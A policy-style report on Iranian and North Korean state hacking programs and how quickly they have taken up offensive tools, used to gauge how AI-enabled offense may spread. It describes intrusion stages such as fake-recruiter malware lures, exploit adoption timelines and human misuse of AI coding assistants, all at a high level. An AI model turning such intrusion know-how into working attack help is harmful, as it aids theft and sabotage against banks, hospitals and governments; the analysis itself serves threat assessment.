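# What Iranian, North Korean and similar cyber programs show about the spread of AI-enabled offense

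## What are middle-power cyber programs, and what can they show about the spread of AI-enabled offense?

Governments have hacked one another for decades. A few, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, have large staffs and build their own tools. Iran and North Korea belong to a second group of poorer states that are cut off from much of the world economy but have hackers who steadily target banks, ministries, hospitals and defense firms abroad. Neither country builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, so any strong model their hackers use comes from elsewhere and takes some time to reach them. Studying the spread of AI-enabled offense means asking how long that takes and what difference the model makes. AI-enabled offense is hacking in which an AI model does part of the work, from writing a deceptive email to running whole steps of a break-in.

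In November 2026, Google described a suspected North Korean group that abused AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe (Reddy 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*).

A middle-power cyber program is the hacking force of a state that neither builds frontier AI models nor ranks with the leading cyber powers. Neither Iran nor North Korea (officially the DPRK) builds frontier models. North Korea lacks advanced chips because of sanctions, and its old power grid might not carry the load that large-scale AI needs, according to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), a security firm's survey of state hacking. But North Korea is closer than Iran to the leading cyber powers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks sanctions evasion, described the North Korean program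 as "approaching the cyber programs of China and Russia" in sophistication in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). "Middle power" is therefore a loose label for North Korea, which has less diplomatic weight than the phrase suggests and more skill at hacking. Russia doesn't fit the label because its hackers are too strong, although TrendAI sees no public evidence that its best AI models match the leading Western ones.

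Other states would also qualify. Security firms have tied long-running espionage groups to Vietnam (OceanLotus) and Pakistan (Transparent Tribe). *Hand and Glove* (2025), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes how authoritarian governments more widely use hackers outside the state. This report focuses mostly on Iran and North Korea because outsiders have published far more about them.

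### Who runs the programs, and what they want

Security firms each name the groups they track, so one group may have half a dozen names. Kimsuky is also APT43 and Emerald Sleet, Andariel is also APT45 and Onyx Sleet, and MuddyWater is also Mango Sandstorm and Earth Vetala. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", an organized group that operates over a long period.) The table follows the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team for North Korea. For Iran, it follows *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment by the security firm SentinelOne.

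| State | Parent body | Groups | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Revolutionary Guards, Intelligence Organization | APT42 | Patient impersonation to get into the accounts of journalists, researchers and activists |
| Iran | Revolutionary Guards, Cyber-Electronic Command | CyberAv3ngers | Tampering with industrial equipment left open to the internet |
| Iran | Ministry of Intelligence and Security | MuddyWater, APT34 | Espionage and long-term access |
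| Iran | Ministry of Intelligence and Security | Void Manticore, behind the public persona "Handala" | Destruction, leaks and intimidation |
| North Korea | Reconnaissance General Bureau, 110 Research Institute | TraderTraitor, CryptoCore, Citrine Sleet, Temp.Hermit | Mostly theft of money |
| North Korea | Reconnaissance General Bureau, 63 Research Center | Kimsuky, TA408, Konni | Espionage |
| North Korea | Reconnaissance General Bureau, Office 970 | Andariel | Theft of military and nuclear technology, with some ransomware |
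| North Korea | Ministry of State Security | APT37 | Spying on defectors, rights groups and the South Korean government |

Iran's cyber operators work mainly for two bodies, the Ministry of Intelligence and Security and the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army. *Iran's Cyber Playbook in the Escalating Regional Conflict* (2026), by the security firm Rapid7, sorts their aims into control at home, intelligence collection, and coercion of adversaries short of open war. Coercion depends heavily on publicity. In March 2026 the US Justice Department seized four websites from the ministry and tied them to psychological operations and the repression of Iranians abroad.

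Private companies do much of the hacking for the Guards. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) counted four Guards organizations that deal with most of these contractors, and found that firms such as Emennet Pasargad shut down and reopened under new names after American indictments. Much of this evidence comes from dissidents' leaks, which Recorded Future describes as sometimes conflicting or impossible to verify. Firmer evidence came in August 2026, when American prosecutors charged 17 members of one company, the Mabna Institute, with hacking for the Guards and other Iranian bodies (the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026)). At about the same time, the Treasury put four of the 17 under sanctions as part of a group that works for the intelligence ministry, so the Guards and the ministry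 draw on some of the same people. Some members of the group put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations, and two of them broke into an Iranian telecommunications company, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*.

North Korea's program is more of a state enterprise. Most of its skill is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the main foreign intelligence agency, which Pyongyang formed in 2009 from army and party units. Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet that relies on unnamed sources inside North Korea, reported that a 2025 reorganization gave the bureau a new name and a wider intelligence role. *Beyond Lazarus*, a September 2026 study by the French security firm Sekoia, treats such reorganizations as a deliberate way to keep the agencies competing for Kim Jong Un's favor and make them harder for foreigners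 to identify.

North Korea stands out for using its cyber program to raise money. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that it stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and says the proceeds help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. Thousands of North Korean IT workers also hold remote jobs under false names, send their pay home and sometimes steal from their employers. Sekoia's researchers connect them to a $62.5 million theft from the Munchables cryptocurrency project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea’s Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters*. North Korea's spies may also have to raise money, since TrendAI suspects that separate North Korean cells share the same malware and each finance their own operations.

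### How an intrusion works

One North Korean routine, which researchers call Contagious Interview, shows most of the stages. Take an imaginary programmer at a cryptocurrency company.

The hackers first find out what the developer they are targeting works on, what code she has published and whether she might like a new job. They then invent a recruiter and a company, and hide malware in a coding test like those real employers set. They message her, and she is flattered and runs the test on her own computer, which lets the malware in. The malware sets itself up to survive a restart and contacts a server the hackers control, through which they send it instructions.

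From there, most break-ins look much the same, whoever is behind them. The hackers collect her saved passwords, check which other machines she can reach, and move from one to the next until they find a system that can approve payments. Then they empty the accounts.

These stages take very different amounts of time. TrendAI reports that in the April 2026 theft of $285 million from the exchange Drift, the attackers spent months deceiving the people who held signing authority, then made the withdrawals in roughly 12 minutes. Most of the labor in such an operation is reading, writing and conversation, which a language model can plausibly share.

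If the programmer had worked for a defense ministry, the same steps would have ended in stolen documents or wiped disks. The choice between the two can come late, because access that an intelligence team gains for spying can serve for sabotage when orders change. SentinelOne regards this as Iran's most valuable asset in cyberspace.

The programmer let the hackers in herself, but hackers also commonly get in through flaws in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists and every user is exposed. An n-day is a flaw that is already public but not yet fixed everywhere; the "n" stands for the number of days since disclosure. TrendAI's survey has examples of each. The Russian group Pawn Storm used a zero-day in Microsoft Office, and had registered its servers about two weeks before the flaw became public. Another Russian group, Earth Dahu, spent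 months exploiting a published flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program that does not update itself. Iran's MuddyWater began scanning the internet for one flaw within days of its announcement.

Attackers need rare skill to find a zero-day, or money to buy one. An n-day comes with a public description, which they must turn into a working attack before victims install the fix. A tool that speeds up that work therefore helps groups that could never find a zero-day on their own.

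### Obtaining a tool, absorbing it and gaining from it

People often say that a hacking capability will "diffuse" to states like these, but the word covers three separate events that may happen at different times or not at all.

A program *obtains* a tool when it can use it, for example by having an account, paying a criminal supplier, or downloading an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how it is used. A program *absorbs* the tool when it uses it regularly in real operations. It *gains* from the tool to the extent that it does better than it would have without it. The size of that gain is usually called uplift.

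Many reports that seem to show a program absorbing AI describe an earlier stage. Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* cited a source who said that Kim ordered a new hacking research center in February 2025, with AI among its subjects. If the source is right, the order is evidence of intent. TrendAI found that North Korea rents hundreds of servers around the world and uses some of them to experiment with AI. This shows that it has obtained some AI capability, but not that it uses AI in operations.

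The gain from absorbing a new tool can be mere efficiency. SentinelOne thinks Iranian operators are probably using generative AI to speed up coding, translation and impersonation, and judges one of Handala's disk-wiping scripts likely AI-assisted. It calls the result an "efficiency multiplier rather than a separate mission set". MuddyWater gained in a similar way from a non-AI tool. On a server that the group very probably ran, TrendAI found a backdoor rented from a Russian-speaking criminal platform, next to the group's own software in Persian. Renting saved money and made the group harder to identify, but nothing found on the server shows whether the backdoor let MuddyWater into any network that its own tools could not have opened.

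The absorption lag, the time between a tool becoming available and a program's first known use of it in an operation, can be measured at least roughly. Suppose a company releases a tool in January, a North Korean team first uses it in April, and an investigator finds traces of that use in July. If the traces are dated, the measured lag is three months. If they aren't, the investigator can only confirm that the tool was in use by July, so the late discovery lengthens the measured lag to six months.

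The measured absorption lag can also be too short. Perhaps only one curious operator used the tool in April, and the unit as a whole took it up a year later or dropped it. The starting date is uncertain too. A customer in California could sign up in January, but a team in a country under sanctions may have had to wait until somebody lent it an account or an equivalent open-weight model appeared. An absorption lag means very little unless its start and end events are stated.

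### Why these states make a useful gauge, and how they mislead

Iran and North Korea are worth watching because they have strong reasons to adopt useful AI tools but face many obstacles. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team calls North Korea "an aggressive and highly risk-acceptant threat actor", and Sekoia traces its program to a doctrine that values hacking as a cheap and deniable weapon against richer enemies. Both countries are under heavy sanctions, and in August 2026 the U.S. Treasury extended those on Iran to anyone operating in its technology sector. North Korea depends on China and Russia for its internet connections. Iran, at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, went through an 88-day shutdown of its international connectivity.

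These programs are also watched unusually closely. After a Russian veto in 2024 ended the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, eleven states set up their own body to replace it, according to the UK government. Security firms track the individual groups from month to month, and American prosecutors publicly name suspects. A new tool is therefore more likely to be discovered if one of these programs uses it than if most other countries do.

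If a tool turns up in North Korean operations soon after its release, that is good evidence that sanctions, poverty and isolation did little to keep it out. A state with similar skills and fewer handicaps could presumably have had it at least as soon. A long lag is much harder to interpret, because the obstacles may have worked, investigators may have missed early uses, or the hackers may have felt no need for the tool while fake job interviews were still making them money.

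North Korea's program is also useful to study because its main product, stolen cryptocurrency, leaves a public trail. Researchers can at least roughly compare how much it steals with its adoption of new tools, which is almost never possible with espionage. But the totals are very noisy. A single theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up $1.4 billion of the $1.65 billion taken in the first nine months of 2025, so a high annual total is weak evidence about the effect of new tools.

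The main reason for caution is that these programs are better at hacking than most states would be. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts at least seven hacking groups inside one branch of the RGB, with a university that supplies graduates to the ranks, and believes that more people now work on North Korea's cyber operations than ever before. Such a team already has targets, servers, money launderers and colleagues who can tell when a model's output is wrong. A government starting from nothing would have to build all of this before an AI tool was much use. AI-enabled offense therefore probably spreads faster in Iran and North Korea than it would in most states. States with less practice may still catch up by buying what they lack. According to Recorded Future, contractors tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards have reportedly sold cyber services and technology in Iraq, Syria and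 Lebanon.

Sanctions can have the opposite effect, making Iran and North Korea slower to adopt AI tools than an equally skilled state that can pay for them normally. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool. Sanctions hardly matter for a model that anyone can download, so practice should matter more in that case. If a model is protected by identity checks and account bans, a state in good standing might well be the first to use it.

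## How quickly did Iran and North Korea pick up offensive tools before AI?

Iran and North Korea were quick to use tools that others had built. Iranian hackers have attacked servers with new exploit code (software that breaks in through a particular flaw) on the day it became public. Both countries have been much slower to build tools of equal quality themselves. No investigator has publicly reported an operation by either country that resembles Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that physically damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

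Investigators can rarely measure an absorption lag exactly, because they seldom know both when it started and when it ended. The table lists the cases where they know both dates or can at least set a limit on the lag.

| Who | What they took up | Obtainable from | First known use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Wiping an oil company's computers | April 2012, when a wiper hit Iran's own oil industry | August 2012 | About 4 months |
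| Iran | Exploits for two widespread flaws, ProxyShell and Log4Shell | 2021 | Soon after | Often several weeks |
| Iran | Exploit for Zoho ManageEngine | January 19, 2023 | January 19, 2023 | Same day |
| Iran | Exploit for IBM Aspera Faspex | February 2, 2023 | By February 7, 2023 | 5 days at most |
| North Korea | EternalBlue, a leaked American exploit for Windows | April 15, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 27 days |
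| Iran-based group, sponsor unproven | EternalBlue | April 2017 | By July 2018 | 15 months at most |
| Iran and North Korea | Sabotage of machinery in the manner of Stuxnet | 2010, when Stuxnet became public | None known | 16 years so far |

### What Iran took from attacks on itself

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The United States and Israel aimed it at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where it took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and made the machines damage themselves. *Iran's Cyber Threat*, Anderson and Sadjadpour's study for the Carnegie Endowment, dates the start of the operation to 2007, and it took even the worm's makers years. A programming error let the worm escape from the plant, according to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), and by 2010 security researchers around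 the world had copies to study.

Iran responded about two years after Stuxnet's exposure, with a very different kind of attack. In April 2012, sabotage malware hit Iran's oil industry. That August, Iranian hackers used malware called Shamoon to destroy data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) connected the two attacks in a secret memo of April 2013, which the whistleblower Edward Snowden later gave to The Intercept. They called the Aramco attack the first of its kind that the agency had seen from Iran, and said Iran had "a clear ability to learn" from others. Iran also had American tools to learn from. Its officials discovered tools for breaking into networks in 2012, and the US and British governments worked together to contain the damage, according to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar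 between Iran, US* (2015).

The four months between the two oil attacks are a doubtful measure of how quickly Iran learned, though. The NSA called the attacks similar, but in the passages that The Intercept quoted, it did not claim that Iran had reused any code. Erasing disks is also relatively simple once hackers control a network. Getting control is harder, and Iranian hackers already had some practice at that. Anderson and Sadjadpour list a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch security firm, which let the Iranian government spy on Gmail users, and a spying campaign called Madi that came to light a month before the Aramco attack. In April 2012, Iran may have picked up mostly the idea that it could wipe an oil company's computers in reprisal.

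Iran's other reprisal that year was even cruder. Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with junk traffic. The NSA dated the attacks from August 2012 and concluded from intercepted communications that they were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program.

### Waiting for somebody else's code

North Korea's best-documented case is WannaCry, which encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and demanded bitcoin to release them. The evidence comes from a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, that the Justice Department unsealed in 2018. No court has tested its allegations, but the complaint gives unusually precise dates.

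The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and Microsoft issued a fix on March 14. On April 15, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, the NSA's working exploit for the flaw. An analyst at the American firm RiskSense wrote about the exploit on his blog on April 18 and 21, and somebody using a North Korean internet address visited the blog on April 23 and 26. On May 9, RiskSense published its own reconstruction of the exploit for security testers. The visitor returned on May 10, 11 and 12. WannaCry began to spread on May 12, 27 days after the leak, or 28 days if the leak happened on April 14, as most accounts say.

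WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, 27 days after the leak and three days after RiskSense's release. The three-day figure is probably closest to how long the hackers needed to work, because researchers at the security firm BAE Systems found that WannaCry likely contained part of RiskSense's code. That suggests the hackers had not adapted the leaked exploit themselves in the preceding weeks, although they were plainly following the subject.

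North Korea already had the ransomware before the May WannaCry attack. The FBI believes the same people wrote two earlier versions, which appeared between February and April and spread only inside networks where the hackers held stolen passwords. The May version was nearly the same ransomware with a new way of spreading. Metadata in the files records 156 minutes of editing for an earlier version's ransom note and four minutes for the May version's.

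WannaCry did a lot of harm but made very little money. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the NHS cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week. By early August about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 altogether. The same group had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh Bank the year before, as MPR News reported in *Feds charge North Korean cyber-operative in Sony hack, ransomware attack* (2018). WannaCry could not automatically match payments to victims, so those who paid normally recovered nothing. It also checked for a particular web address before it ran, and a British researcher stopped most of the outbreak on the first day by registering that address.

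North Korea took up the EternalBlue exploit quickly but built poor malware around it. NotPetya, destructive malware that Western governments blame on Russia, also used EternalBlue in June 2017. A group in Iran, which Symantec called Leafminer, used the exploit to move between machines inside networks the group had already entered. Symantec's *Leafminer* report describes a compromised web server where the hackers stored publicly available exploits and the attack framework from the Shadow Brokers leak, for which they had written their own add-ons.

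Symantec published its findings in July 2018, so the 15 months in the table are an upper limit. The case is also weak evidence about the Iranian state. Symantec's technical director told CyberScoop, a security news site, that his researchers had no evidence of the group's motive or of whether it worked for the government.

The shortest lags in the table come from a subgroup of Mint Sandstorm, Microsoft's (2023) name for a set of Revolutionary Guards hackers that overlaps with APT42. Until 2023 the subgroup often took several weeks to turn public exploit code into successful attacks. On January 19, 2023, it began attacking a flaw in Zoho ManageEngine, software for running company networks, the same day exploit code became public. Two weeks later it took at most five days to start attacking a flaw in Aspera Faspex, a file-transfer program, after exploit code became public.

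These are two cases from one company's observations, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The times are also measured from the release of the exploit code, not from the discovery of the flaw. Both flaws have catalogue numbers from 2022, and Microsoft mentions no attempt by the subgroup to exploit either one until someone else had published a method. The subgroup was acting soon after researchers published their work, much as the North Koreans had with RiskSense.

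The speed-up came a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Microsoft did not connect the two, and running code that a researcher has already written takes little help from a language model. The date matters for later comparisons because if an Iranian team could use a public exploit on the day of its release in January 2023, AI had almost no lag left to remove for that kind of tool. AI could still help teams exploit flaws for which nobody has published an exploit, or go after more flaws at once.

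This speed gets hackers into networks but doesn't guarantee they do much there. The subgroup exploited these flaws indiscriminately, ran a script to look around each network it entered, and sometimes did nothing with what it found. It was also still using Log4Shell against unpatched machines more than a year after the flaw became public.

Some Iranian operations need no exploit. In late 2023 CyberAv3ngers, the Revolutionary Guards' group that tampers with industrial equipment, took over Israeli-made Unitronics controllers at several American water facilities. The devices were open to the internet and still had the maker's default password. The lag before the attack means little, since anyone could have done the same for years. The group probably acted when it did because the war in Gaza gave it a reason to look for Israeli equipment.

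### Contractors, criminals, vendors and allies

Leaks, published code and attacks by an enemy have a visible starting date, but transfers through contractors or private deals usually don't, so the evidence on those transfers is mostly about whether they happened.

Contractors supply people more than tools. The Guards' companies, described in the previous section, do much of the hacking themselves. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts them among the state units, proxies and private firms that Iran has mobilized over about 15 years. North Korea has used a company differently, to earn foreign currency for one of its hacking units. The Justice Department describes the company, Chosun Expo, as a front for the North Korean government. Park worked for it in the Chinese city of Dalian and apparently went home shortly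 before the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. His résumé listed skill in Visual C++, the programming environment used to write most of the malware that investigators attribute to North Korea.

Hackers from both countries can use the criminal market. MuddyWater rented a backdoor there, and in December 2015 a user whom the FBI linked to Park's North Korean group asked on a public hacking forum for an exploit hidden in a document. The user later asked for a sample phishing email that would not land in the spam folder. These are beginners' questions, yet the group carried out the Bangladesh Bank theft about two months after the first request. Its members may have had very different levels of skill, or the group may have wanted to save itself some work.

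The same complaint gives a small example of a supplier trying to keep a tool from North Korea. In November 2013 the group used a false identity to register with Rapid7, which makes Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing whether a network can withstand attack. At one point Rapid7 cut off the account's connections because they came from North Korean addresses, but a later connection from an address outside those ranges got through.

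Of the routes to offensive tools, buying from professional exploit vendors has grown fastest worldwide, but it has the least evidence for Iran and North Korea. In *Zero Tolerance*, a report for the security firm Mandiant, Sadowski (2022) counted at least six zero-days in 2021 that customers of such vendors may have used. By 2025 Google was attributing more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Neither report names Iran or North Korea as a customer. Sanctions would make most vendors wary of selling to them, but the trade is secret, so the lack of reported sales is only weak evidence that none took place.

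Help from allies is even harder to trace. *Digital frontlines* (Khorrami, 2025), an analysis for the Middle East Institute, describes a technology agreement between Tehran and Moscow and a shared approach to propaganda, repression and deniable attacks. It gives no example of a Russian or Chinese hacking tool that Iran received and then used. If allies do pass on tools, the record does not show how long that takes.

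Tools do pass between units of the same country, apparently in spite of the rivalry between agencies. *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) reports that two sets of North Korean hackers used the same exploit kit against a zero-day in the Chrome browser in February 2022. In August 2024 Microsoft caught a North Korean group, probably Citrine Sleet, exploiting another zero-day in Chromium, the software Chrome is built on. The group then installed a concealment tool that analysts had also attributed to Diamond Sleet, a different North Korean group, and Microsoft thinks the two may share it.

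### Building a tool of one's own

The number of zero-days that hackers exploit is the closest thing to a yearly measure of more advanced ability. Mandiant, later with its new owner Google, has counted them each year. Sadowski already listed North Korea among the countries exploiting them in 2021. North Korea was linked to two in 2022, compared with seven for China and two for Russia, and to five in 2024. Google counted at least ten for China in 2025, which it said was double China's 2024 total, so North Korea matched China in 2024 despite having so few resources. Google attributed none to North Korea in 2025.

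The fall from five to zero in one year is very unlikely to mean that North Korea's hackers lost the ability to use zero-days. The count covers only flaws that defenders noticed and disclosed, and defenders often cannot tell who was responsible. Computer Weekly reported that Google could assign a motive to the attackers for only 58 of the 97 zero-days it counted for 2023. The hackers may also have had less use for zero-days, since they made their largest theft, from Bybit, in that same year. The counts also don't show whether North Korean researchers found those five flaws or the state bought some of them, because using a zero-day proves only that a group had it.

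Iran does worse on this measure. Sadowski and Charrier's breakdown for 2022 lists China, North Korea and Russia but not Iran. During the 2026 war, CSIS analyst Nikita Shah noted that Iran still relied on existing flaws more than new ones, and took this as a sign of opportunistic targeting.

Other evidence shows that North Korea developed its tools and operations patiently. The FBI found the same distinctive table of data, which the hackers used to disguise their traffic, in malware from the Sony attack, in backdoors at banks in Asia and in the first version of WannaCry. This suggests that the same people maintained a private code library for years. The hackers also spent at least half a year on the Bangladesh Bank theft. They were sending tailored emails to the bank by August 2015, and from November to January they were inside a bank in the Philippines, using a backdoor that they also used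 in Bangladesh. They sent the fraudulent payment orders after that.

The attack on 3CX, a maker of office telephone software, was more ambitious. In March 2023 customers discovered that the company's updates contained malware. Mandiant, which investigated, traced the break-in to a 3CX employee who had installed a trading program the year before, and found that suspected North Korean hackers had tampered with that program as well. The hackers did not get this operation as a finished tool, and preparing it took a year or more, closer to the pace of the Bangladesh Bank theft than to that of WannaCry.

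The published lags probably make both programs look quicker than they are, because the fast cases are the easiest to see. WannaCry was visible on its victims' screens, and Microsoft could compare the dates of the Iranian attacks with the publication date of the exploit code. A unit that spent a year failing to make a tool work would leave almost no trace.

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a technique that neither Iran nor North Korea has reproduced. A copy of it was of little use because its makers had tailored it to the machinery of one plant, whereas EternalBlue worked on unpatched computers running certain versions of Windows. Reproducing Stuxnet would have required choosing a new target, learning its equipment in detail and probably obtaining new zero-days. CSIS estimates that high-grade destructive tools take months or longer to prepare, must fit their target closely, and lose much of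 their value after one use because defenders can then study them.

North Korea may never have wanted such a weapon, since wrecking machinery earns no money. That explanation is weaker for Iran. Between late 2021 and mid-2022, the Mint Sandstorm subgroup moved from scouting to directly targeting American seaports, energy companies and transit systems, which Microsoft thought might be preparation for destructive retaliation. Iran then fought Israel in June 2025 and the United States and Israel in 2026, and had strong reason to use any such weapon it had.

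Iranian cyberattacks rose in volume by more than 700 percent during the 2025 war, according to Khorrami, but their sophistication was modest and their effects limited. He found that Iranian operators coordinated better than in earlier campaigns, for example by hijacking Israeli security cameras to help adjust missile targeting, but he saw no evidence that their underlying technical ability had substantially improved. Within the same two weeks, the Israel-linked group Predatory Sparrow crippled Iran's Bank Sepah and drained $90 million from Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

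CSIS suggests that air strikes and the internet shutdown also degraded Iran's capacity during the 2026 war, so a poor performance in it doesn't prove a lack of skill. Still, when Handala attacked the American medical technology firm Stryker in 2026, it wiped the company's computers, as Iranian hackers had done to Saudi Aramco in 2012.

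## What decides how fast a state can absorb an offensive tool?

North Korea turned a leaked American exploit into a worldwide attack in about four weeks, but neither North Korea nor Iran has reproduced Stuxnet in 16 years. Political scientists have long studied why some weapons spread faster than others, mostly by looking at ships, aircraft and electricity. They generally found that getting a new weapon is easier than learning to use it well.

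### Cost and upheaval

Under Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz adds that technology with commercial uses tends to spread faster because companies have reasons to copy and sell it. Organizational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a military regards as its main job or lowers the standing of an elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots.

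His main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was committed to battleships and used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

Most offensive hacking tools require little money and little organizational change, the two things Horowitz measures. A leaked exploit is free, and using it doesn't change a hacker's daily work. The same is true of an AI model that drafts emails or fixes code. An agentic attack framework, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out several steps of an intrusion by itself, would be more disruptive because experienced operators would have to become its supervisors. If Horowitz is right, hackers should adopt AI assistants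 quickly and agentic frameworks more slowly. But an Iranian contractor paid by the job, or a North Korean team that has to raise money, may be less attached to old methods than an admiral would be.

Organizational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used a group's age as the measure when he tested his theory on terrorist groups that adopted suicide bombing. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argued in an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size was a better measure. The choice of measure could matter for North Korea, whose main hacking agency dates from 2009 but probably has more hackers than ever.

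### What a stolen design leaves out

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that imitation is slow because weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago, even though spying and trade have made information easier to get. Its main modern case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they explained that stolen designs omit many details and that thousands of people each hold some of the unwritten know-how. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Mauro Gilli said that determination can't replace years of experience, contrary to political scientists' frequent objection that a determined government will find a way.

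Lindsay, a political scientist, concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber capabilities slightly favor strong states over weak ones. He defended this view a year later in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, who thought that many actors could afford such weapons. Lindsay pointed out that the United States had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum did not include the expertise that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

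Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, weighed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. In her Belfer Center summary of the study, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Skilled labor was the largest cost for both sides. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers managed the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers usually pass on such knowledge without writing it down.

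Stuxnet was an unusually demanding operation, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of theft or disk wiping. Slayton thinks breaking into information systems is fairly cheap, and that hackers seem to have the advantage mostly because their goals are simple and defenders manage their systems badly. This fits the record of Iran and North Korea, which have been quick only when the goal was simple.

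### Does software follow the same rules?

Evidence about jets and battleships may be a poor guide to hacking tools. Unlike a battleship, a program can be copied for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Horowitz partly agrees. He expects software to spread faster than hardware, and notes that a finished AI system takes far less computing power to run than to train.

The Gillis think complexity is a particular problem in software. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, they observe that even 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code cause serious trouble in a fighter jet, which runs on millions of lines. But their argument is about writing software, and somebody who copies a finished program doesn't have to write it. Complexity becomes a problem again when the copy has to do something new, such as when a state wants to use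 Stuxnet against a different plant.

The objection is stronger for AI than for earlier software. EternalBlue contained one fixed technique, which the hackers had to fit into their own malware. An open-weight model also has some ability to adapt code to new conditions, which until recently only experienced people could do. Much of the knowledge needed to break into an ordinary office network is in manuals, published exploits and security firms' reports, and a model can learn it from them, but it can't learn the unwritten details of a particular centrifuge hall from such sources. So whether somebody has written the necessary knowledge down probably matters more for AI-enabled offense than whether the weapon is software.

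A free copy of a model can also be expensive to use, because the largest models need costly chips just to run. A state without those chips must rent them or settle for a smaller model.

### The five things a cyber force needs

By 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command, but most rarely used it. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, counts Iran and North Korea among the few states that actively run cyber operations, according to Nakayama's (2023) review of his book *No shortcuts*. Smeets has also given the most detailed breakdown of what hackers need besides a tool, which *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) sorts into five elements. The last column of the table is an estimate of how AI affects each one, based on what models can do and not on measurements of hacking units.

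| Element | What it covers | Likely effect of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hackers, developers, linguists, analysts, planners, support staff | Replaces much routine work and speeds up expert work |
| Exploits | Ways of using flaws in software | Replaces much of the specialist work |
| Toolset | Malware and other programs | Replaces much of the writing and speeds up testing |
| Infrastructure | Servers, fake web domains, lists of targets, practice networks | Speeds up setup but doesn't supply the resources |
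| Organization | Orders, legal powers, and cooperation between units | Leaves it mostly alone |

Smeets thinks **people** matter most, and not only technical staff. A unit also needs people who know the target's language and country, choose targets, register accounts and buy equipment. AI can take over much of the translation, writing and reading. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he said that AI had helped criminals most in making sense of stolen data. He said a gang that takes gigabytes of files from a Latin American company can now find the damaging ones without knowing Spanish, though he admitted that hard evidence for this was still lacking.

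The same help could matter to the Iranian team within Mint Sandstorm that broke into many networks and sometimes did nothing with them. If the team lacked people to read what it had found, a model could do the reading, but it wouldn't help if the networks contained nothing useful.

AI is less useful for judgment and for work that must be done in person. Smeets notes that the United States could wipe an Iranian oil company's data without changing Iranian policy, so somebody still has to decide what an attack should achieve. Stuxnet depended on a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic. Smeets also says that hackers lose skills they don't practice. AI could make up for that, but a unit that relies on it heavily may end up with nobody who notices the AI's mistakes.

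**Exploits** are perhaps the least important element, Smeets told Hear This Idea, although they get the most attention. He quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that in any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. Known flaws remain useful because fixes are slow. Makers of software that supervises industrial equipment take 150 days on average to patch one.

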